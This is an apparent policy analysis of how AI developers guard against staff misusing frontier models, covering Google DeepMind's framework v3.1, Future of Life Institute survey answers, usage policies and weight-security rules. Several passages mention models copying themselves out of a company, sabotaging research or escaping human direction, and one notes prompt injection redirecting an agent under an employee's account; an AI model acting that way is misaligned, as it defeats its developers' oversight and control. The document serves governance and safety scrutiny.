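The framework's one-paragraph section on governance doesn't settle whether background checks and access limits are enough for staff. Google writes there that it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, with legal, compliance and safety reviews. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, criticises the section for leaving out who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

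Another weakness is that Google ties its full assessment of a new model's dangerous capabilities to the first release outside the company. Employees may use a model before Google has established whether the model has reached a threshold, and Google might never fully assess a model it doesn't release. Google does say it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development. It can also judge its models' ability to do AI research by how much they speed up its own work. It has no similar everyday evidence about weapons, because coding and office work reveal little about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

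### When Google added the insider passage

Google added the passage on insider misuse in version 3.1. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025), the misuse condition applied "only for external deployment, not further development", with no mention of internal deployment. That version already implied that internal deployment was excluded, since Google described its misuse safeguards as a process for external deployments. Version 3.1 states the exclusion explicitly and gives a reason for it.

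Google's list of changes in version 3.1 omits both additions. Only one of its six entries concerns insiders, and it describes a higher security standard that Google introduced partly to protect model weights from them. Google had become stricter about theft by insiders, but it had also just written that it saw no need for further measures against misuse by them. Someone who read only the list would conclude that Google had become stricter about insiders in general.

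Google also changed which internal deployments need a review. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the review of large-scale internal deployments as an extension of Google's approach to AI research capability. Version 3.1 of the framework replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". The new test can cover a small team's use of a model to run security systems, which the old test could have missed, but it may exclude a model that thousands of engineers use for routine coding.

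Version 3.1 of the framework was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list of versions in late July 2026. It was probably still in force in October, because Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the tracked levels that version 3.1 introduced. Google has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

The launch of Argon, Google's most powerful model, shows how the rule can work in practice. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six days earlier, *Gemini 4* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, had reported that Gemini 4 was already running in Google's internal coding tool, Antigravity, before its training was finished. The article summarised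 other people's reporting, so it is fairly weak evidence. If it is right, employees were using an unfinished version of Gemini 4 before Google withheld the family's strongest model, Argon, from the public, and the framework didn't require any misuse safeguards on their use.

The Argon report has separate parts on misuse safeguards, controlling the model and loss of control. None of its headings on safeguards or misuse mentions employees or insiders, so any discussion of misuse by staff must be under a heading about something else. The report also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. This suggests that Argon was below the AI research thresholds. In that case, the stricter rule on high-risk staff use would apply to Argon only if it had reached the lower threshold for misalignment.

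### The argument, premise by premise

Google publishes its conclusion about insiders but not the reasoning behind it. The most plausible version of the argument is this:

1. Employees are few compared with customers, and the company knows who they are.
2. The company screens them before it gives them access.
3. It limits which models and tools each of them can use.
4. The added risk of letting them work without misuse safeguards is therefore small.

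The first premise is true, but "few" is relative. The framework is in Google's name, not just Google DeepMind's, and Google has well over 100,000 employees. Suppose one person in a million would try to use a model to make a weapon, 500 million customers use the model behind classifiers that stop 99 per cent of those people, and 100,000 employees use it with no classifier. On average, five dangerous customers would get through, compared with 0.1 dangerous employees. Staff would make up about 2 per cent of the dangerous users who weren't stopped.

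Now suppose the classifiers stop 99.99 per cent of the dangerous customers. On average, only 0.05 would get through, and staff would account for two-thirds of the total. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how insiders make up a larger share of the risk as the safeguards on customers improve. Google could reply that the total risk is far lower in the second case, and that its test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not where it comes from. That is a good reply if the number of employees with access really is limited.

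Google defines an internal deployment as one restricted to Google employees, and an external deployment as one released to "entities outside of Google". Read literally, a tool that contractors can also use is not an internal deployment. If it counts as external, the full misuse process applies, and contractors face stronger safeguards than employees. But a company's systems may not match its written definitions, as Anthropic's lapse with its contractors showed. Google could answer this objection by giving contractors the same checks as employees, or by stating that the external rule covers them.

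Knowing who employees are should also deter misuse, since anyone who asks a dangerous question does so under their own name. This depends on someone keeping records and reading them, and Google doesn't list either among its examples of baseline controls. The system also identifies only the account, so an attacker who has stolen an employee's login appears to have passed every check. An outsider could also use prompt injection to redirect an agent working under that employee's account.

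The best reply is that taking over a Google employee's account is much harder than signing up as a customer and looking for a jailbreak. A successful attacker would probably also find more valuable things to steal than answers about pathogens. Such attacks may well be rare, but account security keeps them rare, and a background check on the account's owner doesn't help.

The second premise concerns what a background check can predict. A check can expose a false identity, an invented career or a criminal record. It is much worse at identifying someone who has never done anything seriously wrong but will. Its results can also go out of date, because a person who was harmless when hired may not be ten years later. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for many years at a US Army biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died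 before trial, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with authorised access to the pathogen.

Even a good background check would reduce the risk only modestly. If it kept out half of the dangerous applicants, the share of dangerous employees would fall from one in a million to one in two million. In Google's defence, the check is only part of the screening. Getting hired takes months and uncommon skills, so it is a slow and uncertain way to get answers from a chatbot. Colleagues may also notice if someone starts to behave strangely. These points are quite convincing about an outsider who might apply for a job in order to misuse a model, but less so about an employee whose intentions change after years at the company.

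Access limits, the third premise, could reduce the risk far more than background checks. If one person in a million is dangerous, a group of 100,000 employees has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one, while a group of 200 has a 0.02 per cent chance. If only 200 people could use a model without its safeguards, the case for relying on vetting would be strong.

Google doesn't specify what its access limits cover. They might apply only to the weights, to versions that refuse fewer requests, or to every unreleased model. A coding assistant is most useful when many engineers have it, so Google has a commercial incentive to give more staff access.

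Google may give most employees the same protected product as customers and reserve unprotected versions for a few testers, which would be sensible. Classifiers would then protect against misuse by most of the workforce, and vetting would replace them only for the testers. This would support a much narrower claim than the one in the framework, where Google treats baseline controls as enough for insiders in general.

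The conclusion also depends on how much harm one person could do. These thresholds concern severe harm, so a 10 per cent chance that a workforce includes a dangerous person is less tolerable than it would be if the worst outcome were a stolen laptop. But an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and most would fail even with good advice. The chance of an attack is therefore much lower than the chance that a dangerous person is on the staff.

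Google strengthened its protection against insiders who steal weights but left misuse to baseline controls. There is a reasonable explanation for the difference. Someone who steals the weights can run the model unsupervised indefinitely and pass it on to others. An employee who asks it questions has to use Google's systems each time, which gives the company repeated chances to notice misuse, though these are worth little if no one is looking at the conversations.

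### Whether vetting can replace a classifier

Vetting assesses a person, usually before they have done anything, while a classifier assesses a request. They fail for different reasons, so using both is safer than using either alone. Suppose vetting misses half of the dangerous people and a classifier misses 5 per cent of their attempts. If the failures are independent, 2.5 per cent of attempts get past both. Without vetting, that figure rises to 5 per cent, and without the classifier it rises to 50 per cent. To make up for a missing classifier in this example, vetting would have to catch 97.5 per cent of dangerous people.

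The main argument for relying on vetting is that classifiers also block people with legitimate reasons for their requests. A biologist may need to discuss a pathogen, and a security engineer may need to write a working attack to fix the flaw it exploits. Someone also has to connect the classifier to every new internal tool and maintain that connection. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted in their frameworks that trust, or other controls, can sometimes replace a classifier.

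Google also accepts vetting in place of guardrails for some outsiders. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the company first gave Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. If vetting is enough for people at other organisations, it might seem more than enough for Google's own employees.

But the defenders are a select group with a professional reason to see what the model can do without its guardrails, which a payroll clerk at Google doesn't have, however trustworthy they are. Because the defenders work outside Google, the framework also requires Google to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before giving them access. Google can skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release of this kind, but not that decision. The framework doesn't require any decision about misuse for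 an employee using the same model.

As a middle course, Google could keep the classifiers on for all staff by default and exempt people whose work requires it, such as testers and some scientists. Google already has to build misuse safeguards for customers, so extending them to an internal chat tool should take relatively little work, and most office workers would rarely notice them. Google might object that its engineers could reduce the total risk more by improving the safeguards on customers, who send nearly all of the dangerous requests. That objection is fair for a research cluster where the classifiers would be hard to install, but weak for a tool that could send its requests through the same service customers use.

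Google's position is therefore reasonable for a small group of people who need unrestricted models, but the framework doesn't give enough evidence to justify it for the whole workforce. That judgement depends most on how many employees can use a model without classifiers.

The phrase "at this stage" suggests that Google may change its position, but Google doesn't say what would lead it to. Its frameworks normally apply stricter rules when a model's capabilities cross a defined threshold. The passage on insiders already covers the highest misuse levels Google has defined, so a model could become far better at helping to make weapons without crossing another threshold that would require Google to reconsider.

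## What other developers have said, and a 2025 survey that asked directly

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies which safeguards they required when they gave a new model to their own staff. Three companies replied in time for its July report. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, ticked all five safeguards on the Institute's list. xAI ticked only one, logging internal use. OpenAI ticked none and referred to its framework's rule for Critical models.

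### The five safeguards on the list

The Institute grades the companies about twice a year and sends each of them a survey, which includes three questions on internal deployment. As the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) records, the question about safeguards concerned "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams have access for normal use. Companies could tick any of these:

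- measures against misuse that work while the model is answering, including for cyber and biological risks
- limits on access to helpful-only models, with staff getting access for a limited time if they apply and have a legitimate research need
- logging of everything staff type and everything the model answers, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, such as harmful use or a model's unexpected attempts to act in the real world
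- live monitoring, with software that automatically edits or regenerates suspicious answers

They could also tick "none of the above", describe something else, or say they had a written plan to start logging once models reached a certain capability.

The box on measures against misuse is the most relevant to whether employees work behind the same safeguards as customers, because it would cover blocking classifiers. Live monitoring could also stop a dangerous answer from reaching an employee. Logging and analysis would usually reveal misuse only afterwards. Only the box on helpful-only models deals with exemptions. It is quite demanding, since a company that ticks it says that staff must apply for access and give a reason, and that their access expires.

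The Institute's definition of broad deployment leaves a large gap because it excludes "development access", where only particular teams are testing a model or developing it further. A company could truthfully tick every box while a hundred researchers used its newest model with no classifier.

### How the answers changed

The Future of Life Institute repeated the question for the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of its *AI Safety Index*. Only Z.ai and xAI appear to have ticked any of the five boxes. xAI didn't return the 2026 survey.

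| Safeguard required | Z.ai, July 2025 | Z.ai, Dec 2025 | Z.ai, July 2026 | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against misuse | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Limits on helpful-only models | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Logging for 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Analysis of all interactions | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Live monitoring | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |

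The July 2026 answers in the table are probably Z.ai's, though this is less certain than the rest. They fit the summary by the Future of Life Institute, which credits Z.ai with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation".

Z.ai's answers are hard to accept as an accurate record of what it did. If they were all accurate, the company stopped requiring three safeguards, including its measures against misuse, within about five months in 2025 and required all three again by the following summer. That is possible, but it seems more likely that different people filled in the form, or that respondents disagreed about what counts as a requirement. Z.ai also changed its answer to a separate question about how strictly it manages the risks of internal deployment. In July 2025 it said that its requirements were less stringent than those for external release, in December that they were the same, and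 in 2026, it seems, that they were less stringent again.

xAI's answers changed too, but they are more believable in one respect. In both 2025 surveys the company said that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Companies knew that a panel of experts would see their answers when grading them, so xAI had little reason to say this unless it was true. The answer is compatible with the two safeguards it ticked in December, because the question about risk management concerned safety testing, and a company can put a classifier on an internal tool without testing the model first.

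xAI's July answer would have left an employee's request unblocked but recorded. Whether anyone would have read the record is another matter. In the same survey, xAI reported three full-time technical staff working as AI safety engineers and one on product safety. Four people could run automated searches of the logs, but they could not read much of what a company's staff type.

### OpenAI's three replies

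OpenAI gave the same answer in July and December 2025. It restated its framework's rule for Critical models and said it had no such models at the time. When asked about specific safeguards, it referred back to this answer, so it named none that covered its staff's use of the models it had.

In its longer 2026 reply, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that once models reach High capability in cybersecurity, internal deployment becomes something to consider, "not because of misuse", but because such a model could remove a bottleneck to other dangers. Its example is a model that is inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research and now has the skill to succeed. This is the most explicit evidence that OpenAI's attention to internal deployment came from concern about its models, not its employees. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the reply predates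 the November statement in which OpenAI mentioned misuse by people.

In the same reply, OpenAI said that its monitoring of internal coding agents raises an alert when an action may go against the user's intent or may break OpenAI's internal security or compliance policies. An employee who told an agent to attack another company would not trigger the first kind of alert, because the agent would be doing what the employee wanted, but could well trigger the second if the policies forbid the attack. OpenAI wrote that the monitor covers all "standard" deployments of coding agents, which leaves out ordinary chat.

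OpenAI gave the same answer to another of the three questions in all three editions. The Future of Life Institute asked whether outside organisations finish their safety tests before many teams inside the company get the model, and OpenAI answered that they finish afterwards. The Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

### Companies that left the question blank

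Most of the companies in the index have never answered this question by ticking a box or describing a safeguard. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not return the survey, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in the December edition, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. Meta joined in 2026, when the companies that did not take part were xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French developer Mistral. None of the three editions covers Microsoft or Amazon, so neither has given comparable answers.

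Anthropic returned the survey but did not answer this question. Its completed form, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), contains one sentence on it. Anthropic wrote that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach to safeguards" and that each safeguard depended on the product surface, the classifier, the type of harm and the use case.

This answer is almost certainly true but gives a reader very little information. It implies that Anthropic did not apply one set of safeguards to all internal use, since otherwise it could have ticked the boxes, but it doesn't specify which surfaces had classifiers. When Anthropic returned the form, its biological-weapons classifiers had been blocking nothing on its contractors' platforms for about half a year. Anthropic had not intended this difference between surfaces and did not yet know about it.

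In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey but appear to have left the question on internal safeguards blank. Companies could answer "none of the above", so a blank should not be read as that answer. The instructions let companies skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient, and a company with a complicated set of internal tools might reasonably find this one difficult, as Anthropic's sentence suggests. Still, the survey included a text box for explanations, and OpenAI used it.

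Asked about its framework, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that everything version 3.1 required of it was "fully implemented and operational", the highest of the four levels on offer. But version 3.1 requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment, so Google could give this answer honestly even if none of its internal tools had a classifier.

### What a ticked box can establish

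A tick is useful because it puts a company on record about a specific safeguard at a known date. The Future of Life Institute's list also separates measures that work while the model is answering from logs that someone may read later, a distinction companies often blur when they describe their "safeguards" in their own words. Because the answers are public, employees who know that one is false can, in principle, say so. This may be difficult at Z.ai, where the Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel.

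But a tick leaves most of the six questions unanswered, and it is vague even about safeguards. A company that ticks the box for measures against misuse could mean classifiers at the same settings as for customers, weaker classifiers, or a standing instruction telling the model to be careful.

Another problem is that the box for analysing interactions covers both harmful use by people and unexpected actions by models. A company whose software looks only for misbehaving agents might tick it in good faith, which could mislead readers about whether the company monitors its staff. This is a realistic risk because OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about monitoring their models than about monitoring their staff.

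The question is also about what a company requires, which can differ from what happens, and a survey can't reveal failures that the company answering it hasn't found. If Anthropic had ticked the misuse box in late 2025, it might have done so in good faith, but the answer would still have been wrong for its contractors.

The Future of Life Institute itself seems to give limited weight to ticks that a company hasn't supported with published evidence. One of its indicators covers monitoring and control of models during internal deployment, and general statements without technical details, thresholds or dates don't count towards it. In July 2025 the Institute listed "none found" under implemented safeguards for all seven companies, including Zhipu, which had just ticked live monitoring and the analysis of all interactions but published nothing to support those answers. The indicator concerns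 misaligned models, so it doesn't assess safeguards against misuse by staff.

A tick on the form records only the company's current status, so a company that stopped logging the next day would break no commitment. Even published commitments have proved easy to change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits.

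The survey would be much more useful with two follow-up questions for each box: what share of staff and contractors does the safeguard cover, and when did the company last test it? Without them, the most informative answers are those in which a company admits a gap. xAI said it has no formal requirements, and OpenAI said outside tests finish after staff have the model. Both answers are more informative than Z.ai's five ticked boxes.

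### xAI and Meta

xAI turned its draft Risk Management Framework into a formal policy in August 2025. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's index welcomed its numerical thresholds for a few critical risks but found that xAI did not specify what would happen when a model crossed one. The 2026 edition repeats the criticism, noting that no procedure connects a breach to a decision about deployment. Without that connection, a threshold can't reliably trigger safeguards for customers, let alone for staff. The evidence that xAI requires misuse safeguards on internal use is therefore the box it ticked in December 2025, and that box has no later answer to confirm it.

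Meta now has a second version of its policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of it. The Institute's reviewers noted that Meta now describes in more detail how it identifies risks and has added provisions on loss of control, meaning a model that escapes human direction. As at OpenAI and Google, the concern is what models might do by themselves. This doesn't establish that a classifier screens a Meta employee's questions about pathogens, and Meta skipped the survey question that would have covered this.

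### Chinese developers and published weights

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had not yet published a safety framework, so the company with the most ticks for staff safeguards has no public rules to compare them with. It says that within the previous year it had tested returning a model to an earlier version within 12 hours, including in internal deployments, and had also tested tightening safeguards quickly. Few companies mention these abilities, but a company would need one of them if it discovered staff using a model without its classifiers. OpenAI described similar abilities, but its example was withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had become too flattering to customers.

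DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework either, and neither has replied to the survey in any edition that covered it. Their silence is weaker evidence than a Western company's would be. The Future of Life Institute cautions that its index rewards self-governance and voluntary disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China relies more on regulation. The 2026 edition describes Alibaba's safety work as divided between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team. That work might include controls on staff, but the description doesn't show that it does.

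According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta had made the weights of their frontier models public as of December 2025. Outsiders can run these models without safeguards, just as employees can, so a classifier on a developer's internal tools would do little to reduce the overall risk from its published model.

The question still matters for models that these companies have not yet published or have decided to keep. If a developer withholds a new model's weights because tests show that the model can help with biological weapons, only the developer's employees can use it. Safeguards on staff use would then matter as much as they do at a company that never publishes weights. The controls that Z.ai ticked could be valuable in this situation, if they exist and apply before release.

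## Whether usage policies and security measures bind employees

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish rules on what people may do with their AI products, but none of them mentions its own staff in those rules. Their security measures do cover staff, but most of these guard against theft of the model weights. If an employee with permission to use a model asks it for help with a biological weapon, almost none of the published measures would stop it from answering.

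### Whom the usage policies address

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the widest wording. It applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Anthropic's examples are people who use its apps, developers and businesses on its API, customers who use Claude through cloud companies, and users of other companies' products built on Claude. The list doesn't mention employees, but it isn't exhaustive, and an Anthropic lawyer who types a question into Claude.ai is plainly submitting an input to a product.

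Whether the policy covers an internal tool is less clear, because the tool would have to count as a product or service. A research tool that runs an unreleased model for 50 engineers is hard to describe as either. The platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers are also doubtful cases, since Anthropic pays the contractors to use the model.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, govern "your use of OpenAI services", so it is again unclear whether they cover internal tools. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the changes in that version, none of which concerns employees.

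Google's rules are narrower but easier to apply. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers generative AI only in the Google products and services "that refer to this policy". Whether it covers an internal coding tool therefore depends on whether the tool refers to the policy.

| Policy | Employee using the public app | Employee using an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered if the tool counts as a product or service |
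| OpenAI | Covered | Covered if the tool counts as an OpenAI service |
| Google | Covered if the app refers to the policy | Covered if the tool refers to the policy |

The companies seem to have written some of the prohibitions with only outsiders in mind. Anthropic bans jailbreaking, and training AI models on Claude's outputs, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its staff do both as part of their jobs, so the policy fits them only if a work assignment counts as authorisation. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards" and offers case-by-case exceptions to "specific partners". Red-teamers on OpenAI's staff are not partners, so their ordinary work would break the policy if it applied to them as written. OpenAI presumably has other rules for its testers.

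Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar hint. Its recommendations for developers of AI that can automate research mention "an internal Usage Policy", which would be odd if Anthropic thought that a public usage policy already covered employees.

The policies forbid help with a biological weapon, no matter who they cover. Anthropic's ban is the most detailed and includes modifying a biological agent to make it more lethal or easier to transmit. OpenAI bans weapons development of any kind. Google's policy prohibits content that facilitates terrorism or gives instructions for making illegal or regulated substances, but it has no entry for biological weapons.

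### What replaces a ban when the user is an employee

A usage policy binds a customer through a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the usage policy, and people accept the terms by using the service. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate its policies in much the same way. An employee with a personal account accepts these terms like anyone else. At work, the employee has access because of the job, and the employment contract matters most. A contractor hired through a vendor may have signed only the vendor's contract, and the developer's rules then bind the contractor only if that contract includes them.

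Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use to catch customers who break the rules. Anthropic may warn these customers or slow, limit, suspend, or end their access. Its real-time safeguards may also block an answer, though the company notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. People who break OpenAI's rules may lose access or face other penalties, and they can appeal.

Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users when it confirms a violation. It may restrict repeat violators' use of its AI products or their whole Google account, and they can appeal an account restriction.

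The company needs a substitute for each of these steps when the user is an employee. An internal rule has to forbid the request, a person or software has to notice it, and a manager has to be able to cut off access, dismiss the employee or call the police. Dismissal is a heavier penalty than an account ban because a banned customer can try to open another account, though Anthropic's policy forbids this, while a dismissed employee should lose all internal access to the models at once.

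Detection is the weaker part, because a team that monitors customers sees staff use only if engineers have connected the internal tools to the team's systems. During Anthropic's lapse with its contractors, the classifiers recorded nothing, so even a rule against weapons work in every contract would not have made a breach more visible.

The threat of dismissal also has little effect on someone who is planning a mass killing. Stopping such a person depends on how quickly the company finds out. Growing and spreading a pathogen takes much longer than reading a model's answer, so a reviewer who sees the transcript the next morning could still alert the police in time. A review many months later might come after the attack, when the transcript could only serve as evidence.

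If a company uses AI to search staff logs, its own usage policy may restrict what it does with the results. Anthropic treats using Claude to evaluate a worker's behaviour, including for dismissal, as high-risk, so a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation and the worker must be told that AI helped produce it. If Anthropic follows this rule itself, Claude can flag an employee's conversation, but a qualified person must review any recommendation to dismiss the employee before the company acts on it.

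### Which internal rules are public

Anthropic has published at least one of its internal policies, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. The company released an update to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates. The policy gives employees several ways to report a possible breach of the safety framework, and the update added a way to make informal inquiries.

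Anthropic describes this policy as covering reports of the company's failures, not what employees may ask a model. An engineer could use it to report that Anthropic had dropped a safeguard it had promised to keep. It is less clear whether the policy would cover a report that a colleague was asking Claude about pathogens, since that might be personal misconduct and not a breach of the framework.

A few rules about staff also appear in the safety frameworks. The baseline security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, called for regular security training and an insider risk programme that ties access to job roles. Under another rule, Anthropic filtered the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training that customers can use to adapt a model, for harmful material. It would consider switching the filter off only for extremely low-risk uses "that involve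 company personnel". It is unclear from the wording whether "company" means Anthropic or the customer.

Companies normally keep their staff codes confidential, so they may well have stricter rules that they haven't published. A company could settle whether its usage policy binds employees by publishing one sentence, such as "Staff must follow the usage policy on every internal tool unless the head of safeguards has exempted them". That sentence would not show whether anyone enforces the policy.

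### Why guarding the weights does not limit what people ask

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. An employee whose internal tool has no blocking classifier already has some of that access. The thief can also do other things, such as retrain the model, but these may not matter to someone who wants only a few answers about a pathogen.

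The limits on outgoing data that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 slow the theft of a model's weights far more than they slow an employee taking out the model's answers. For example, if the weights take up one terabyte and data can leave at no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 116 days, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. A long written answer of 10 kilobytes would take a tenth of a second, and the employee could also read it on the screen and copy it by hand.

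Two-person approval for access to model weights doesn't restrict an employee's use of an ordinary chat tool either, because the employee only exchanges text with a server that has already loaded the weights.

Better weight security can shift more staff use to tools that don't expose the weights. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic wanted to give researchers convenient tools "without direct access to model weights". This is sensible because fewer people can then steal the weights. But these tools can still give dangerous answers unless the company also limits what people can get from them.

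Weight security helps protect a model's refusal training from staff. Google points out that someone who modifies a model's weights without permission may be able to remove its trained safeguards, and Anthropic noted in 2025 that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove. An employee with free access to the weights could therefore make a private version that refuses nothing. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, but it has no effect on reduced-refusal versions that the company itself has made and authorized people to use.

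### The insiders Anthropic left out in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections against theft of model weights that it was about to apply for the first time. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

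Anthropic's footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A junior engineer who can ask for an hour on such a system therefore counts as sophisticated. Everyone else is a basic insider, whatever their technical skill. The standard required robust controls against basic insiders but left out sophisticated ones, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights.

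Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two capability thresholds that triggered the standard. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works across nearly all dangerous questions, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. For AI that can do the work of a junior researcher, it worried mainly about the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

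A weak point in the argument about weapons is that a single thief can give many people access, instead of a few, by posting the weights online. Google writes that a leak of weights from a model with serious weapons capabilities "could be highly damaging" because some of these threats are hard to defend against. Anthropic could reply that most thieves would keep or sell such a valuable file, but its changelog doesn't discuss a possible leak.

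The same argument is stronger for an employee who only asks the model questions, since that person can pass on the answers but not the model. But it still depends on there being few insiders, and Anthropic's systems treated traffic from many contractors as internal.

The exclusion concerned only the theft of weights and did not permit staff to use models without safeguards. The same document still defined deployment safeguards as covering employees. The exclusion reduced what Anthropic had to demonstrate but left it free to do more. The two-person approval that Anthropic announced with Opus 4 also restricts sophisticated insiders, and the company promised to keep improving its protections against them.

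Version 3 replaced the old standards, and its table of capability thresholds doesn't repeat the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic still promises for weapons of a known type include "a number of noteworthy security controls". Since ASL-3 left out sophisticated insiders, this commitment probably does too. The matching industry recommendation covers only precautions against opportunistic theft. Only the later recommendation on malicious insiders, for AI that can automate research, goes further, and it includes considering unauthorised changes to the models.

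### Security Level 2+ at Google

Google takes its security levels from a scale that RAND, a research organisation, devised for protecting model weights. Google added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced outside groups that don't work for a state. Google recommends this level for models that reach any of its critical thresholds for misuse.

Two of the possible extra measures deal directly with staff: a dedicated insider risk team, and background checks and identity verification for "personnel with sensitive access". The other examples are more technical, such as checking training data for tampering, simulating attacks by capable hackers, and having people ready to respond to incidents at any hour.

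Google introduces the list with "may include, for example", so it hasn't committed to any of these measures. It can also accept a lower level of security than recommended if it judges that level adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models no better. Google says that in practice its security may commonly exceed the recommended level.

Google's framework mentions background checks twice, first in the passage on security as an example of a measure added to level 2, and again in the passage on insider misuse as an example of the "baseline controls" that Google considers sufficient for staff. The added checks may be stricter, or Google may use the same ones for both purposes. If they are the same, level 2+ adds less protection against insider misuse than the list suggests.

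An insider risk team could add more, because it can monitor people after they are hired. But Google includes the team among its measures against theft and unauthorised modification of model weights. The framework doesn't establish that the team would also look at what employees ask a model.

### OpenAI's controls on people and access

OpenAI describes its controls more firmly, in a document it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI says there that "personnel (employees and contractors)" undergo screening and regular training. The explicit mention of contractors is valuable because many of Anthropic's vendors had inadequate screening. OpenAI also monitors for anomalous activity inside the company and runs models in sandboxes, sealed environments that by default restrict what data can leave.

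OpenAI also allows only authorised staff "interface access" to the parameters, or weights, of unreleased models. It regularly reviews who can have this access, limits the rate of use and monitors it. The phrase could mean access through any tool that lets staff use an unreleased model, including a chat window, or only through tools that could expose the weights themselves. Google uses almost the same phrase in its passage on preventing theft, which favours the narrower reading.

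Even on the broad reading, OpenAI doesn't clearly promise to record what staff ask its models. It writes that the "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged". Provisioning means giving someone access, so the log might show when an engineer received access but not what the engineer typed. The control also applies only to unreleased models, so it doesn't cover staff who use a released model without its classifiers.

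Independent assessments support OpenAI's general claims about security. The company lists penetration tests, outside audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. These are useful evidence that a company manages access to its systems properly, but they are not designed to test whether an authorised employee can get dangerous biological advice.

### One employee with valid access

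In a hypothetical case, an employee who has passed a background check has permission to use a capable model through an internal chat tool with no blocking classifier. The model's refusal training fails, and over two weeks the employee asks 40 questions about making a pathogen spread more easily and gets answers.

| Measure | Listed by | When it acts | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check or screening | Google (possible measure), OpenAI | Usually before access | None, because the employee passed |
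| Two-person approval for weights | Anthropic, OpenAI | When someone seeks access to the weights | None |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic, OpenAI | When data leaves a secure system | None, because the answers appear on the employee's screen |
| Limits on interface access | OpenAI | Before and during use of unreleased models | Little, because the employee has permission and asks only 40 questions |
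| Monitoring for anomalies | OpenAI | During or after use | Could raise an alert if it reads conversations |
| Insider risk team | Google (possible measure) | Usually after a warning sign | Could investigate if something draws its attention |

Of the security measures OpenAI lists, anomaly monitoring has the best chance of catching this employee. Such software looks for unusual behaviour, often in logins, downloads and file access, but all of these would look normal here. If the monitoring also covers conversations, an accountant who suddenly asks about viruses should stand out, but a biosecurity tester asking the same 40 questions would seem to be doing their job.

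At Google, the background check is already over and can't help further, and the insider risk team, if there is one, needs a reason to investigate. A worried colleague or an automated alert might provide one, but Google doesn't promise in its framework to have automated alerts for what staff ask its models.

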